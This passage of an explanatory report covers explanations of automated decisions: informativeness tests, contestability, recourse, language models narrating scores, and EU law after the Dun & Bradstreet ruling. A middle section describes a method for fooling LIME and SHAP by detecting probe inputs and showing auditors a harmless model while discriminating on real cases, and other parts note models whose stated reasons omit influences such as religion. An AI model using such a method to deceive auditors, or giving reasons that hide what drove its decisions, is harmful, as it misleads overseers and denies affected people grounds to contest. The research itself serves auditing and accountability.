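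Directional differences are better evidence of unequal treatment. Explanations for women were on average 17.3 words longer than those for men and gave more distinct reasons. Explanations for Muslims gave on average 1.55 fewer distinct reasons than those for Christians, but this result comes from only eight scenarios. No directional difference by race or age was statistically significant. Four of Veldanda's 25 directional comparisons were significant, and chance alone would produce about one. Nobody rated the explanations, so it is unclear whether the longer ones were more useful.

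Veldanda told the two models with the largest disparities either to ignore personal characteristics or to give everyone equally detailed and respectful explanations. Neither instruction significantly reduced the differences in the explanations' length, tone or reading level. An insurer could check its own letters by generating each explanation under several names from each group, keeping the facts and the decision the same, and having people compare the results without seeing the names.

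## Can an affected person use an explanation to contest or reverse a decision?

An affected person can contest a decision or seek recourse, meaning a change they can make that would reverse it. Standard explanations are weak grounds for contesting a decision, because each one reveals little about how the model treats other cases and the operator chooses which one to send. They are more useful for recourse, but a person can fix what the explanation mentions and still be refused again.

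Most research on these questions concerns tabular data, meaning rows of values such as income and age. So suppose the insurer has a third model, which scores a form listing the amount claimed, the age of the car and similar facts.

### What an explanation rules out

If the insurer writes "We would have paid if you had claimed £2,000 instead of £2,500", the claimant will probably assume that a claim for £1,900 would have been paid too. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) presents a four-step test for when an explanation supports any such conclusion about other cases.

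1. Start with a class of functions F that contains every model the claimant considers possible, such as all smooth functions or all decision trees.
2. Keep the functions that give this claim the same score as the real model. Call this set F_predict.
3. Of those, keep the functions for which the explanation would also be correct. Call this set F_explain.
4. Draw a random sample S of other claims and compare the scores that the two sets can produce on it.

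The explanation is informative if

Pr( F_explain on S is strictly smaller than F_predict on S ) > 0

There must be some chance of drawing a sample on which the explanation rules out a pattern of scores that the decision alone left open. This requirement is easy to meet, since ruling out a pattern in a tiny region around one claim is enough.

Counterfactuals fail the test when the model could be any smooth function, because a smooth function can pass through any finite set of points. Whatever scores a model gives to a thousand other claims, some smooth function gives those same scores and also approves the claim for £2,000. The counterfactual shows the decision only at £2,000, and the model could still reject the claim at £1,999. Sending the claimant more counterfactuals does not help, because the result holds for any finite number of them.

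A limit on the model's slope changes this. Günther and colleagues use scores from −1 to 1, with the decision changing at 0. Suppose positive scores mean "pay", the rejected claim scores −0.2, and the counterfactual scores 0.6. Suppose also that the score can change by at most 2 per unit of distance. To fall from 0.6 to 0, the score then needs a distance of at least

0.6 / 2 = 0.3

so no reversal is possible within 0.3 of the counterfactual. If one unit is £1,000 and the other facts stay the same, every claim between £1,700 and £2,300 would pass. The claimant's assumption about £1,900 was safe, and a smaller reduction would have been enough. From the original score alone, the claimant could have worked out only that claims within 0.2 / 2 = 0.1, or £100, of the original would also fail.

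This calculation requires the counterfactual, its score and the limit on the slope. If the counterfactual is certain to be the nearest one, the score and the limit are unnecessary, because every claim closer to the original must get the same decision as the original. But practical search programs can't guarantee that they have found the nearest counterfactual. Other kinds of explanation depend on different background knowledge.

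| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any smooth function, even one with a limited slope | A function whose slope is limited and cannot change too quickly |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Counterfactual found by search | Any smooth function, or a tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth, or a function with a limited slope if the counterfactual's score is known |
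| Counterfactual certain to be the nearest | None of these | Any of these |

These failures occur even if the operator is honest and computes the explanation perfectly. Günther and colleagues still consider explanations useful to developers looking for bugs. They treat informativeness as a minimum requirement, so an explanation can meet it and still not help anyone.

The proofs cover tabular data, and the researchers leave text and language models to future work. For images, the same reasoning suggests that a slope limit would have to be very loose. Changing every colour value in the car photograph by a single step could move the linear score about twelve times as far as needed to reverse the decision. A limit that allowed for this would protect the decision only against changes of less than a twelfth of a step per colour value, which are too small for an image file to record. Networks trained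 to resist adversarial examples should have gentler slopes, so their counterfactuals may be more informative.

For text, a tight slope limit would be undesirable if distance means the number of edited words, because a good model's output has to change sharply when "had stopped" becomes "had not stopped". A reworded statement that passes therefore gives the claimant little assurance that a statement differing from it by one word would also pass.

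### Evidence that can overturn a decision

An explanation can expose a fault in the model without showing that a given decision was wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) analyses what a person can infer when an explanation conflicts with common sense. Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would raise an applicant's chance of approval. If common sense is right, the model's estimates must be wrong somewhere near this applicant, but its estimate for the applicant could still be correct.

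The same problem affects counterfactuals. If two nearly identical applicants should get the same decision and the model treats them differently, it has made a mistake about one of them, but the mistake may be that it approved the other applicant. The two may not even deserve the same decision. For example, a lender can rightly refuse a 17-year-old and approve an otherwise identical 18-year-old. Leonelli adds that a person who disputes a LIME or SHAP explanation is disputing an approximation of the model, so the operator can admit that the explanation is wrong without admitting anything about the decision.

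Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, set a lower standard, requiring only enough evidence of a possible error to trigger a review. A counterfactual can meet this standard in cases of discrimination. "You would have been offered an interview if you had been white" is a reason to reopen the decision, even if a smaller change, such as another year of experience, would also have led to an interview.

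A program that searches for useful advice would never produce an explanation based on a feature the person cannot change, because nobody can act on it. Yet these tend to be the features that matter for contesting a decision. There may also be many combinations to test. For example, the decision might have been different if the person were a white man, but not if only their race or only their sex were changed. With five suspect yes-or-no features, there are 2⁵ − 1 = 31 combinations of changes to test.

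Many errors are as simple as a wrong figure in a record. Huang and Grote describe an applicant whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual explanation would expose the mistake only if it mentioned that ratio. If the bank showed her the record, she could spot the error directly.

According to Freiesleben and colleagues, three kinds of evidence should lead an operator to reverse a decision by its own standards. One is wrong data, provided that correcting it changes the outcome. Another is a relevant fact that the model never received. For example, if a detection program flags a student for cheating, the student could produce handwritten notes or the document's version history. But the operator has no model that takes such facts into account, so the student has to persuade a person that they matter.

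The remaining kind is disagreement among equally good models. If, as in the earlier example, 40 of 100 retrained models would pay the claim, at least 40 of the 100 are wrong, whichever answer is right. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore treat 40% as a lower bound on the probability that the decision was wrong, unless the insurer has a good reason to prefer its own model. However, the bound is an average over all the models the insurer might have trained. If the claim should be rejected, the 40 models that would pay it are wrong and the insurer's model was right. Disagreement on this scale is therefore a strong argument for human review but a weaker one for payment.

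Both papers also recommend what-if access, which would let affected people run the model on a limited number of inputs they choose. The claimant could then test a suspicion even if the insurer's explanation doesn't address it. Huang and Grote explain that queries must be limited because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people.

A person who can make only a few queries has to choose them well, which can require expert knowledge. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a health model predicts that a vegan man is at high risk of chronic fatigue. Vegan diets often contain less iron, so the prediction is reasonable in general. But he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that in his case causes too much iron. To object, he would have to know how diet, iron and fatigue are connected. Huang and Grote suggest that case workers could help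 people choose their queries, although this would raise the cost. They argue from examples like this one and have not tested the proposal.

### When the operator chooses the explanation

An operator that expects a complaint has an incentive to give the least revealing explanation of a decision, whereas a developer debugging the model wants the most revealing one. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that this conflict of interest between operators and affected people undermines post-hoc explanations in the disputes where those people need them.

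The operator can choose among honest explanations that disagree, so it does not have to lie. Bordt and colleagues applied four methods (two versions of SHAP, LIME, and one based on counterfactuals) to the same model's prediction for the same person, using 12 features from an income dataset. One version of SHAP gave the first feature a large influence, while the counterfactual method ranked the ninth feature highest. Because each method defines influence differently, there is no agreed way to decide which was right. The operator can also change a method's settings or the reference data that the method compares the person with.

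The insurer can also choose which counterfactual to disclose. It could tell the claimant that a claim for a lower amount would have passed, and leave out that the same claim from a different postcode would have passed too. Both statements would be true, but only the one about the postcode would give the claimant grounds for complaint.

A dishonest operator can go further and build a model that produces harmless explanations. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploit the fact that both methods run the model on altered inputs that do not look like real cases. They train a detector to tell the two apart and combine two classifiers:

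e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real case, and ψ(x) otherwise

In this setup, a discriminatory classifier f makes the decisions about real people, while LIME and SHAP mostly measure ψ, a classifier that uses only a harmless feature.

In the experiments, f based its decisions only on race in two crime datasets and only on sex in a dataset of German loan applicants. After the attack, LIME ranked the harmless feature first for every test case in the crime datasets and for 91% of the loan applicants. The attack on SHAP succeeded in 84% to 100% of cases. The combined classifier built to fool LIME made the same decision as f in every real test case, but the one built to fool SHAP agreed with f in only 75% to 91% of them.

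The attack failed when the detector could not distinguish altered inputs from real ones, so probes that fill gaps with realistic content should make the attack harder. The classifiers built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so an examiner who used several methods might notice a conflict. But models not built to deceive also produce conflicting explanations, so a conflict alone would not prove that anyone had cheated.

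### Audits, courts and facts about stability

An auditor would not need an explanation method to expose the classifiers that Slack and colleagues built. In the data on criminal defendants, the classifier f labelled every African American defendant high-risk and everyone else low-risk, so counting its decisions by race would reveal the bias. Bordt and colleagues argue more generally that an examiner with enough access to verify explanations can usually test the decisions directly, which makes the explanations redundant.

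Such an audit protects people as a group, but it may not help an individual claimant. Huang and Grote point out that a model can perform similarly across groups and still treat a particular person differently because of their race. To detect this, someone has to run the model on that person's file.

A court could give this access to an expert it appoints, without making the model public. The expert could choose the explanation method, test the claimant's suspicions and compare the recorded data with the facts. This would remove most of the insurer's freedom to choose a convenient explanation. It would work only if the insurer had kept the version of the model that made the decision. Even then, the expert might not find a single true reason for the decision, because a complicated model generally does not have one, as Bordt and colleagues argue.

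Günther and colleagues propose another remedy, which is to make the explanation more informative by adding facts about how simple or stable the model is. For example, the insurer could write that it would have paid any claim between £1,700 and £2,300. The claimant could use that range without knowing what a slope is.

The claimant would still have to trust the insurer's figures. An auditor could not confirm a slope limit just by running the model on many forms, since the score might change sharply between any two of them. The auditor would have to derive the limit from how the insurer built the model or from an analysis of its weights. That favours models with a simple structure, and so does Bordt and colleagues' conclusion that a society unwilling to leave operators any discretion has to forbid black boxes and require models that people can interpret.

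### Changes a person can make

Recourse requires less proof than a complaint, because the person doesn't have to show that the model was wrong. They need a change that they can make and that would reverse the decision. Features such as savings or the size of a loan are actionable, meaning that the person can change them, while others, such as age and place of birth, are immutable. "You would have got an interview if you were three years younger" therefore offers no recourse, even if it is a valid counterfactual.

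A person may be unable to change even an actionable feature without changing others. Huang and Grote describe earlier research that criticised counterfactuals for ignoring how features affect each other. For example, a higher income usually leads to higher savings, so advice that treats the two as separate may involve more change than necessary. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* suggests a partial remedy: calculating the effect of changing income and career together, so that the result describes a realistic situation.

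Ideally, the change a person makes to reverse a decision also makes the new decision correct. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant who follows the advice, gets the loan and then repays it. But a person who rewrites an application in a more formal tone may get a different decision without becoming more likely to repay.

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) identifies several assumptions behind advice of this kind. The table shows how each could fail for a loan applicant.

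| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The change corresponds to a real action | "Increase your income by £5,000" does not explain how |
| The spread of values in the training data is enough to compare changes in different features | Two changes may be equally common among applicants but require very different effort |
| The features matter only for this decision | Moving to a cheaper area may help the application but lengthen the journey to work |
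| The model stays the same | The lender retrains it while the applicant is saving |
| The model is monotonic, so more of a helpful feature never hurts | Very high incomes may count against applicants if they often go with irregular self-employment |
| There are only two outcomes | The lender may approve the loan at a much higher interest rate |

An operator could reduce some of these problems by promising to honour its advice for a fixed period, even if it retrains the model. Solving others requires knowledge of the applicant's life that the operator does not have. Someone who cares for a relative may find it easier to borrow less than to work more. If the lender chooses which advice to give, it makes that choice for the applicant, and to choose well it would have to collect more personal information, which the applicant may not want to give. Barocas and colleagues also describe a tension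 between making explanations useful and keeping the model hidden, since every additional option reveals more about how the model decides.

### A true reason and a second refusal

Advice can also fail because it is incomplete. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has more than $100,000 in assets and owns a suitable home, and either fact alone rules out admission. Given the rules and the application, the language model Gemma-4-12B correctly explained that the assets were over the limit and cited the right regulation. But if the family brought its assets under the limit and reapplied, the home would still disqualify it.

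Arunkumar calls an explanation recourse-valid if some change to the features it cites would reverse the decision without changing what the person is asking for. When several reasons are each enough for a refusal, the explanation must cite at least one feature from every reason. In the housing case, the reasons are {assets} and {home}, which have no feature in common, so an explanation has to cite both. If every reason shared a feature, citing that one would be enough.

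The study covers three rule systems for American benefits (food assistance, public housing and student aid) and four that control access to software or how people may configure it. Twenty language models wrote 141,750 explanations of 420 refusals. In six of the seven systems, 95% to 100% of refusals with two or more reasons had no single correct reason that was enough for recourse.

When a refusal has several reasons, checking that an explanation cites a true one does little to show whether it would help the person reverse the decision. Such checks were no better than guessing at identifying the explanations that would help (AUC 0.49), and 37% of explanations that named at least one reason in full would have left the person with another refusal. When a refusal had only one reason, the AUC was 0.93 for the smaller open models, because citing that reason was all that recourse required.

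GPT-6 Luna, used as a judge, had the same difficulty when it rated whether the reasons were correct, with an AUC of 0.62. When it rated whether acting on the explanation would get the request approved, the AUC was 0.97. An operator that reviews its letters only for accuracy could miss this failure almost entirely.

More capable models did better. On refusals with several reasons, the five commercial models, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, gave recourse-valid explanations 92% to 99% of the time, compared with 23% to 70% for the smaller open models. The commercial models' average fell to 84% when a refusal had four or more independent reasons. Asking for every rule that caused the refusal raised the rate by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 open models that had started below 90%. In a test on three small models, asking what the person would need to change made almost no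 difference.

Even these figures are optimistic, because an explanation counts as recourse-valid if any change to the cited features would work, even if the explanation never suggests that change. Arunkumar also asked 13 models to address the applicant and tested the changes they proposed. The advice worked as written in 8% to 56% of explanations, depending on the model, while 37% to 95% were recourse-valid.

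Sometimes an applicant can do nothing to reverse a refusal. When features that applicants cannot change were held fixed, this was true of 45% of the food-assistance refusals that had several reasons, 70% of those for student aid and 86% of those for public housing. These percentages were calculated as if every combination of facts were equally likely, so they do not describe real applicants, but they show that an honest letter may have to tell some people not to reapply. The study did not measure whether the models would produce such letters.

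All of these results depend on decision rules that were known exactly. The largest system had 5,376 possible combinations of facts, so a program could list every reason for every refusal. Nobody can make such a list for a learned model with many inputs. The percentages therefore do not carry over to the insurer's models, but the same kind of failure can occur there, as with the two patches of rust on the car door, either of which was enough for a rejection.

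The language models also usually had the policy text. When Gemma-4-31B had to explain refusals without it, the share of recourse-valid explanations fell from 97% to 58%, and for public housing from 100% to 15%. Explaining a learned model's decision is closer to this second condition, because there is no policy text to read. But the insurer can still test the advice on the learned model before it sends the letter.

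### Language models that narrate credit scores

Operators might use a language model to turn another model's output into readable reasons. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk Models?* with two models that predict whether borrowers will default. One was a logistic regression, which adds up a contribution from each feature, and the other was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. For each borrower, the researchers ranked the 24 features by their contributions for the regression and by their SHAP values for XGBoost.

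GPT-4 Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash received the correct ranking of features and had to return it as a list. They made one mistake in 3,000 outputs, when Claude changed "Number of Delinquencies in Past 2 Years" to "Past 2 Months". This tested only copying, since the models wrote no sentences. It does not show whether a full letter would keep the ranking intact or correctly state which features counted against the borrower.

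The results were very different when the language models saw only the borrower's details, the predicted probability of default and the actual outcome. When asked for the four most important features, they named between 6% and 23% of those on the reference list on average. Four features chosen at random from the 24 would match about 17%. With two worked examples in the prompt, the average rose to between 18% and 52%, depending on the two models involved.

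Geng and colleagues suggest that the language models relied on general ideas about credit risk. A letter written this way could sound sensible to any borrower but give a typical lender's reasons instead of those of the model that made the decision. A low match does not always prove an error, because a different attribution method would have produced a different reference list. The language models are also older than those in the study of refused requests, but that study found a similar pattern. Three small models gave recourse-valid explanations 95% of the time when the prompt listed every reason. An operator that wants a language model to write its letters should therefore calculate the reasons separately and use the language model only to put them into words.

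### What recipients understand and trust

Much of the case for counterfactual explanations depends on claims about what ordinary people want and understand. According to *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), the psychologist Ruth Byrne argues that people affected by decisions often prefer explanations that show how to get a better outcome. Huang and Grote note that children learn to reason about what might have been sometime between the ages of five and twelve, so most adults should be able to follow a sentence like "You would have got the loan with $5,000 more income."

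A person can understand an explanation without knowing how to use it to contest a decision. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, an American job applicant with bipolar disorder who lost out on low-skilled service jobs because of personality tests. The explanation "You would have got an interview with a higher test score" is easy to understand. To base a complaint on it, Behm also needed to realise that his condition could have lowered his score, and to show that the condition did not affect his work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support this, but another applicant with the same explanation might have no such evidence.

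These arguments are not based on observations of recipients. Arunkumar's study used language models as simulated readers. In Hong and Roth's experiment, described earlier, people read GPT-4's explanations, and their confidence rose much more than their accuracy. But they were predicting answers to general questions and had nothing at stake. A direct test would give explanations to people who have been refused something, then track whether they notice errors in their records and whether their second applications succeed.

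More trust may be a bad result if it makes a rejected claimant less likely to appeal against a wrong decision. Bordt and colleagues compare a model's explanation with a human expert's. People come to trust an expert whose explanations they can check over many years, and the expert has a reason to be truthful because a false explanation would damage that relationship. A rejected claimant may receive only one letter and have no way to check it.

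## What explanation does European Union law require?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right to an explanation when a computer alone makes an important decision about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that the operator must explain how it actually used the person's data to reach the result. This is fairly easy for a score computed from a short form, harder for a photograph and hardest for free text. The EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation, which also covers some decisions that a person makes with a model's help, but this right may have little effect for years.

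### The GDPR provisions and the dispute over them

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the operator must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Suppose the insurer also sells policies in the EU, and its models reject the claim without any employee looking at it. The insurer would probably rely on the contract exception, so the claimant would have these rights.

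Article 22 does not mention an explanation. Recital 71 includes a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards people should have, but recitals are part of a law's preamble, which guides interpretation and is not binding by itself. Article 15(1)(h), which is binding, instead entitles a person who asks to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions covered by Article 22, and to information about their significance and envisaged consequences. Articles 13 and 14 require operators to provide the same information without a request.

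Legal scholars disagreed about whether these provisions created a right to explanation. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR created no right to an explanation of a particular decision. The European Parliament had proposed one for the binding text, but the final law mentions it only in the recital. They also took the phrase "envisaged consequences" to suggest a general description that an operator could write before making any decision. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that year that information about the logic is meaningful only if people can use it, for example to contest a decision, and that a right to such information amounts to a right to explanation.

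On the first view, the insurer could send every claimant the same sentence: "Our model examines photographs for signs of earlier damage." On the second, it would have to tell this claimant something about this claim.

### When a score counts as a decision

An operator can also argue that it made no automated decision. After a lender turned down an applicant with a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions.

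The Court of Justice disagreed in December 2023. Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) summarise its test in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for Austria's social affairs ministry. Calculating a score of someone's ability to pay is itself an automated decision if a third party relies heavily on the score when it makes, carries out or ends a contract with that person. Without this rule, the applicant might have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had computed the score and SCHUFA had not refused the loan.

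A decision can fall under Article 22 even when a person is involved. Wendehorst and Dorffner explain that, for a decision to fall outside it, the employee must have the training and authority to depart from the computer's suggestion. Before the SCHUFA ruling, many lawyers thought that a genuine review of each case was enough, even if reviewers tended to follow the computer. If the SCHUFA test also applies within a single company, an insurer whose staff confirm nearly every rejection could no longer be sure that its decisions fall outside Article 22.

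### The ten-euro phone contract

The case that settled the main question concerned a mobile phone contract for €10 a month. An Austrian phone company refused to enter into or extend the contract with a woman, identified in the court record as CK, because an automated credit assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria indicated that she was not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved in the assessment. The agency went to court, claiming that a trade secret protected it from having to tell her more than it already had.

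The agency had given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had been "given equal weighting". The information it disclosed showed very good credit standing, but in the actual profiling it had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month, and she had no way to find out why the two differed.

Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against the agency in October 2019. CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but the city refused, saying the agency had done enough, although it had disclosed nothing new since the ruling. CK then sued in Vienna's Administrative Court, which had to work out exactly what the agency had to disclose to her and appointed an expert to help.

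The expert thought the agency should disclose at least:

- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value CK had received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

To let CK check the answer, the agency would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. This would involve other people's data and the agency's alleged trade secrets, so the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required. The Court waited for the SCHUFA case to be decided and ruled on 27 February 2025.

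### What the Court required

The Court of Justice of the EU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of the result it produced. The Court reasoned, much as Selbst and Powles do, that the right exists mainly so that people can express their point of view and contest the decision, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. The operator must therefore explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to obtain the specific result.

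The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The person must be able to understand which of their data the operator used. An operator can't avoid the duty by arguing that its system is too complex. In CK's case, the agency also had to explain how the actual profiling had produced a different result from the one it had disclosed.

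Instead of adopting the expert's list, the Court suggested in paragraph 62 that the Vienna court could accept a simpler explanation that told CK to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell had recommended in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. But the Court mentioned it only as one possibility for profiling of this kind and left the judgment to the national court, so an operator can't assume that one counterfactual will always be enough.

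If an operator believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's personal data, it must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied access whenever disclosure would endanger a trade secret. The Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because the interests must be weighed in each case.

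The Vienna court had also asked whether the person must be able to check that the explanation is accurate. The Court answered only in part. CK can demand her own data and check them for mistakes, but the Court did not give her a general right to compare the explanation with the model. Supervisory authorities can require an operator to provide any information they need, so a claimant who suspects a false explanation would have to involve an authority or a court.

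### Applying the standard to other explanations

CK's score came from facts such as her age and address. The Court did not discuss neural networks, heat maps or language models, so we can only infer how its standard applies to them. The table compares some common explanations with the Court's wording.

| What the operator sends | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights or formula | It is exactly what the operator applied | The Court held that a complex formula is not enough |
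| The rules of a short, readable model | They state the actual procedure in words | Very little, if the person also learns which rule decided the case |
| Feature attributions from LIME or SHAP | They indicate which data counted and in which direction | Two methods can give conflicting numbers for one decision |
| A heat map of a photograph | It is concise | It shows where the model found evidence but not what the evidence was |
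| A description of the training data | It is accurate and easy to write | It is the same for everyone, so it does not explain the result |

Paragraph 62 suits the insurer's third model, which scores a form. If the form has six entries that can each take ten values, testing every change to a single entry takes 6 × 9 = 54 runs. Testing all one million possible forms takes about 17 minutes at a thousand runs a second. For each entry, the insurer could then tell the claimant the smallest change that would have led to payment, or that no change to that entry alone would have helped. This explanation would be accurate, concern the model that made the decision, and fit on one page.

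The insurer could still leave out an awkward variation, such as the effect of the postcode. That omission would be hard to reconcile with the Court's view that the right covers "all relevant information" about the procedure and principles, but the Court gave no test for when a list of variations is complete.

The explanation should include data that the person can't change, because the right exists mainly to let people contest decisions. If CK were told that she would have got the contract had she been ten years older, she would know what to complain about, even though this would not help her get a phone. The judgment does not require an operator to advise people on how to succeed next time, or to disclose that equally accurate models would have decided differently.

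#### The photograph

In the photograph case, the insurer can easily identify which data it used. It is harder to explain how different data would have changed the decision, because the smallest change that reverses it is probably invisible. Nobody could understand an accurate report of that change.

A realistic edited picture would meet the standard better. Recital 58 of the GDPR mentions visualisation as a suitable way to inform people in some cases. The insurer would have to check that the image generator had not changed anything else that affected the score, and describe the edit in words: "The claim would have passed without the rust on the door." But neither the insurer nor the claimant would know what the network had detected in that part of the picture, so the explanation would cover how the data affected the result but hardly any "principle".

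#### The written statement

For the written statement, it is unclear what counts as a variation in the data. The statement contains both facts about the accident and the claimant's choice of words, and the model may respond to either. Suppose the score falls below 0.5 when the insurer changes "had stopped" to "had not stopped". The claimant could infer that the other driver's behaviour counted against the claim. But the model might have responded to a phrase that was common in past fraudulent claims, and a paraphrase that kept the original meaning might also have brought the score below 0.5.

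An editing method such as MiCE may change dozens of words, so the full rewritten statement would not be a concise explanation. If the insurer gave only three of the changes, it would have to test whether those three were enough to reverse the decision.

If a general language model's decisions vary between runs, chance is part of the procedure the insurer actually applied, and an explanation that leaves it out would be misleading.

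The insurer could quote its instructions to the language model, which are principles in the ordinary sense of the word. But the model may not have applied them, since the models that Karvonen and Marks tested did not always follow a warning against discrimination. Before citing a rule from its instructions, the insurer should rerun the claim without that rule to check whether the outcome depends on it.

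### Could the model's own explanation be enough?

The insurer might have the language model write the letter. The letter would probably be concise and in plain language, the parts of the standard that a reader can check just by reading it.

However, the words "actually applied" make accuracy part of the legal requirement, and self-explanations often leave out influences that experiments can detect. Suppose the letter gives inconsistent dates as the reason for rejection, but correcting the dates leaves the probability of rejection unchanged. The insurer would then have described a principle that made no difference to this claim. CK's complaint was similar, since "equal weighting" did not explain her result.

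It is harder to say when an omission breaks the rule. A concise explanation always leaves something out, and the Court rejected descriptions of every step. A court would probably accept a letter that omitted an influence too weak to affect the outcome, but it would have good reason to reject one that omitted the deciding influence, because the claimant could not contest an influence they had not been told about.

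The omission would be most serious if the influence were unlawful. Article 22 generally forbids automated decisions based on special categories of data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health. In some of the cases that Arcuschin and colleagues studied, religion affected a loan decision but the model's reasoning didn't mention it. A letter based on that reasoning would leave out the applicant's best ground for complaint.

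The word "actually" and the Court's insistence that the agency explain the real profiling both count against an operator that argues "principles" means only the general criteria it set for the system. Those criteria are the same as the causes of a particular output when a program follows written rules, but the two can differ in a learned model. An operator that described only its criteria would then be explaining what it intended the system to do.

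An insurer would be safer treating the self-explanation as a draft and testing each reason in it on the model before sending the letter. These tests wouldn't reveal an influence the draft omitted, so the insurer should also test for likely ones, such as the claimant's name.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The European Commission proposed amending the GDPR on 19 November 2025 in its Digital Omnibus package. One change would clarify that a fully automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it, so operators could rely on the contract exception more confidently. According to the law firm Arendt's *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus*, the proposal would also allow operators to charge for or refuse access requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive. People obtain an explanation under Article 15 by making an access request, so a broad reading of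 "excessive" could make explanations harder to get.

The change to Article 22 met resistance, and a draft compromise among the member states appeared to drop it, according to the March 2026 *Assessment of the first draft* by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. On 21 October, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that it had agreed its position. The Council will next negotiate with the European Parliament, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Members of the Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments of their own, according to *Data Privacy Ranking* by the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. Until the institutions agree on a final text, the current Article 22 and the Court's reading of Article 15 remain the law.

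### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, contains its own right to explanation. Under the current text, published as *Article 86* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The duty to explain falls on the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, rather than on the company that developed it.

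The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also rest on the output of a high-risk system from Annex III, a list of sensitive uses, other than the safety components of critical infrastructure. Wendehorst and Dorffner set out the list, which includes systems for:

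- selecting job applicants and evaluating employees
- admitting students and marking their work
- deciding on public benefits
- scoring creditworthiness, though not detecting financial fraud
- assessing risks and setting prices in health and life insurance

Motor insurance claims are not on the list, so the claimant can't use Article 86 and has to rely on the GDPR.

For the uses on the list, Article 86 covers more than fully automated decisions. Wendehorst and Dorffner argue that it covers any use of a system's output that can, by its nature, materially influence the result. But recital 171 refers to decisions based mainly on the output. If a caseworker refuses a benefits application after reading a score alongside ten other documents, the applicant might have a right to an explanation under the broader reading but not under the recital's.

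Under another exception, a system on the list is not high-risk if it does not materially influence decisions. Wendehorst and Dorffner accept that Article 86 then doesn't apply. But they do not think the deployer of a high-risk system can avoid the duty to explain by claiming to have used the system only in a minor way, because deployers could then defeat the right whenever they liked.

Article 86 may also require less detail than the GDPR. An employer could write that a program had ranked 300 applicants, that a recruiter had considered only the top 20, and that the applicant had ranked 140th because of limited experience. This describes the system's role and a main element of the decision, but not how the program computed the ranking, which an employer that bought the program may not know. Recital 171 adds that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, which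 supports requiring more detail.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Wendehorst and Dorffner think the SCHUFA ruling removed much of the need for it. Its practical impact may be limited because the GDPR provides an equivalent right, according to a contribution published by the research programme AlgoSoc. Article 86 matters most when a human takes a real part in the decision, since the GDPR right may not apply then.

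### Does the postponement delay Article 86?

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, the date given in the Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025). The European Parliament and Council of the EU's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect a week before that date and postponed many of the rules for the high-risk systems in Annex III to 2 December 2027.

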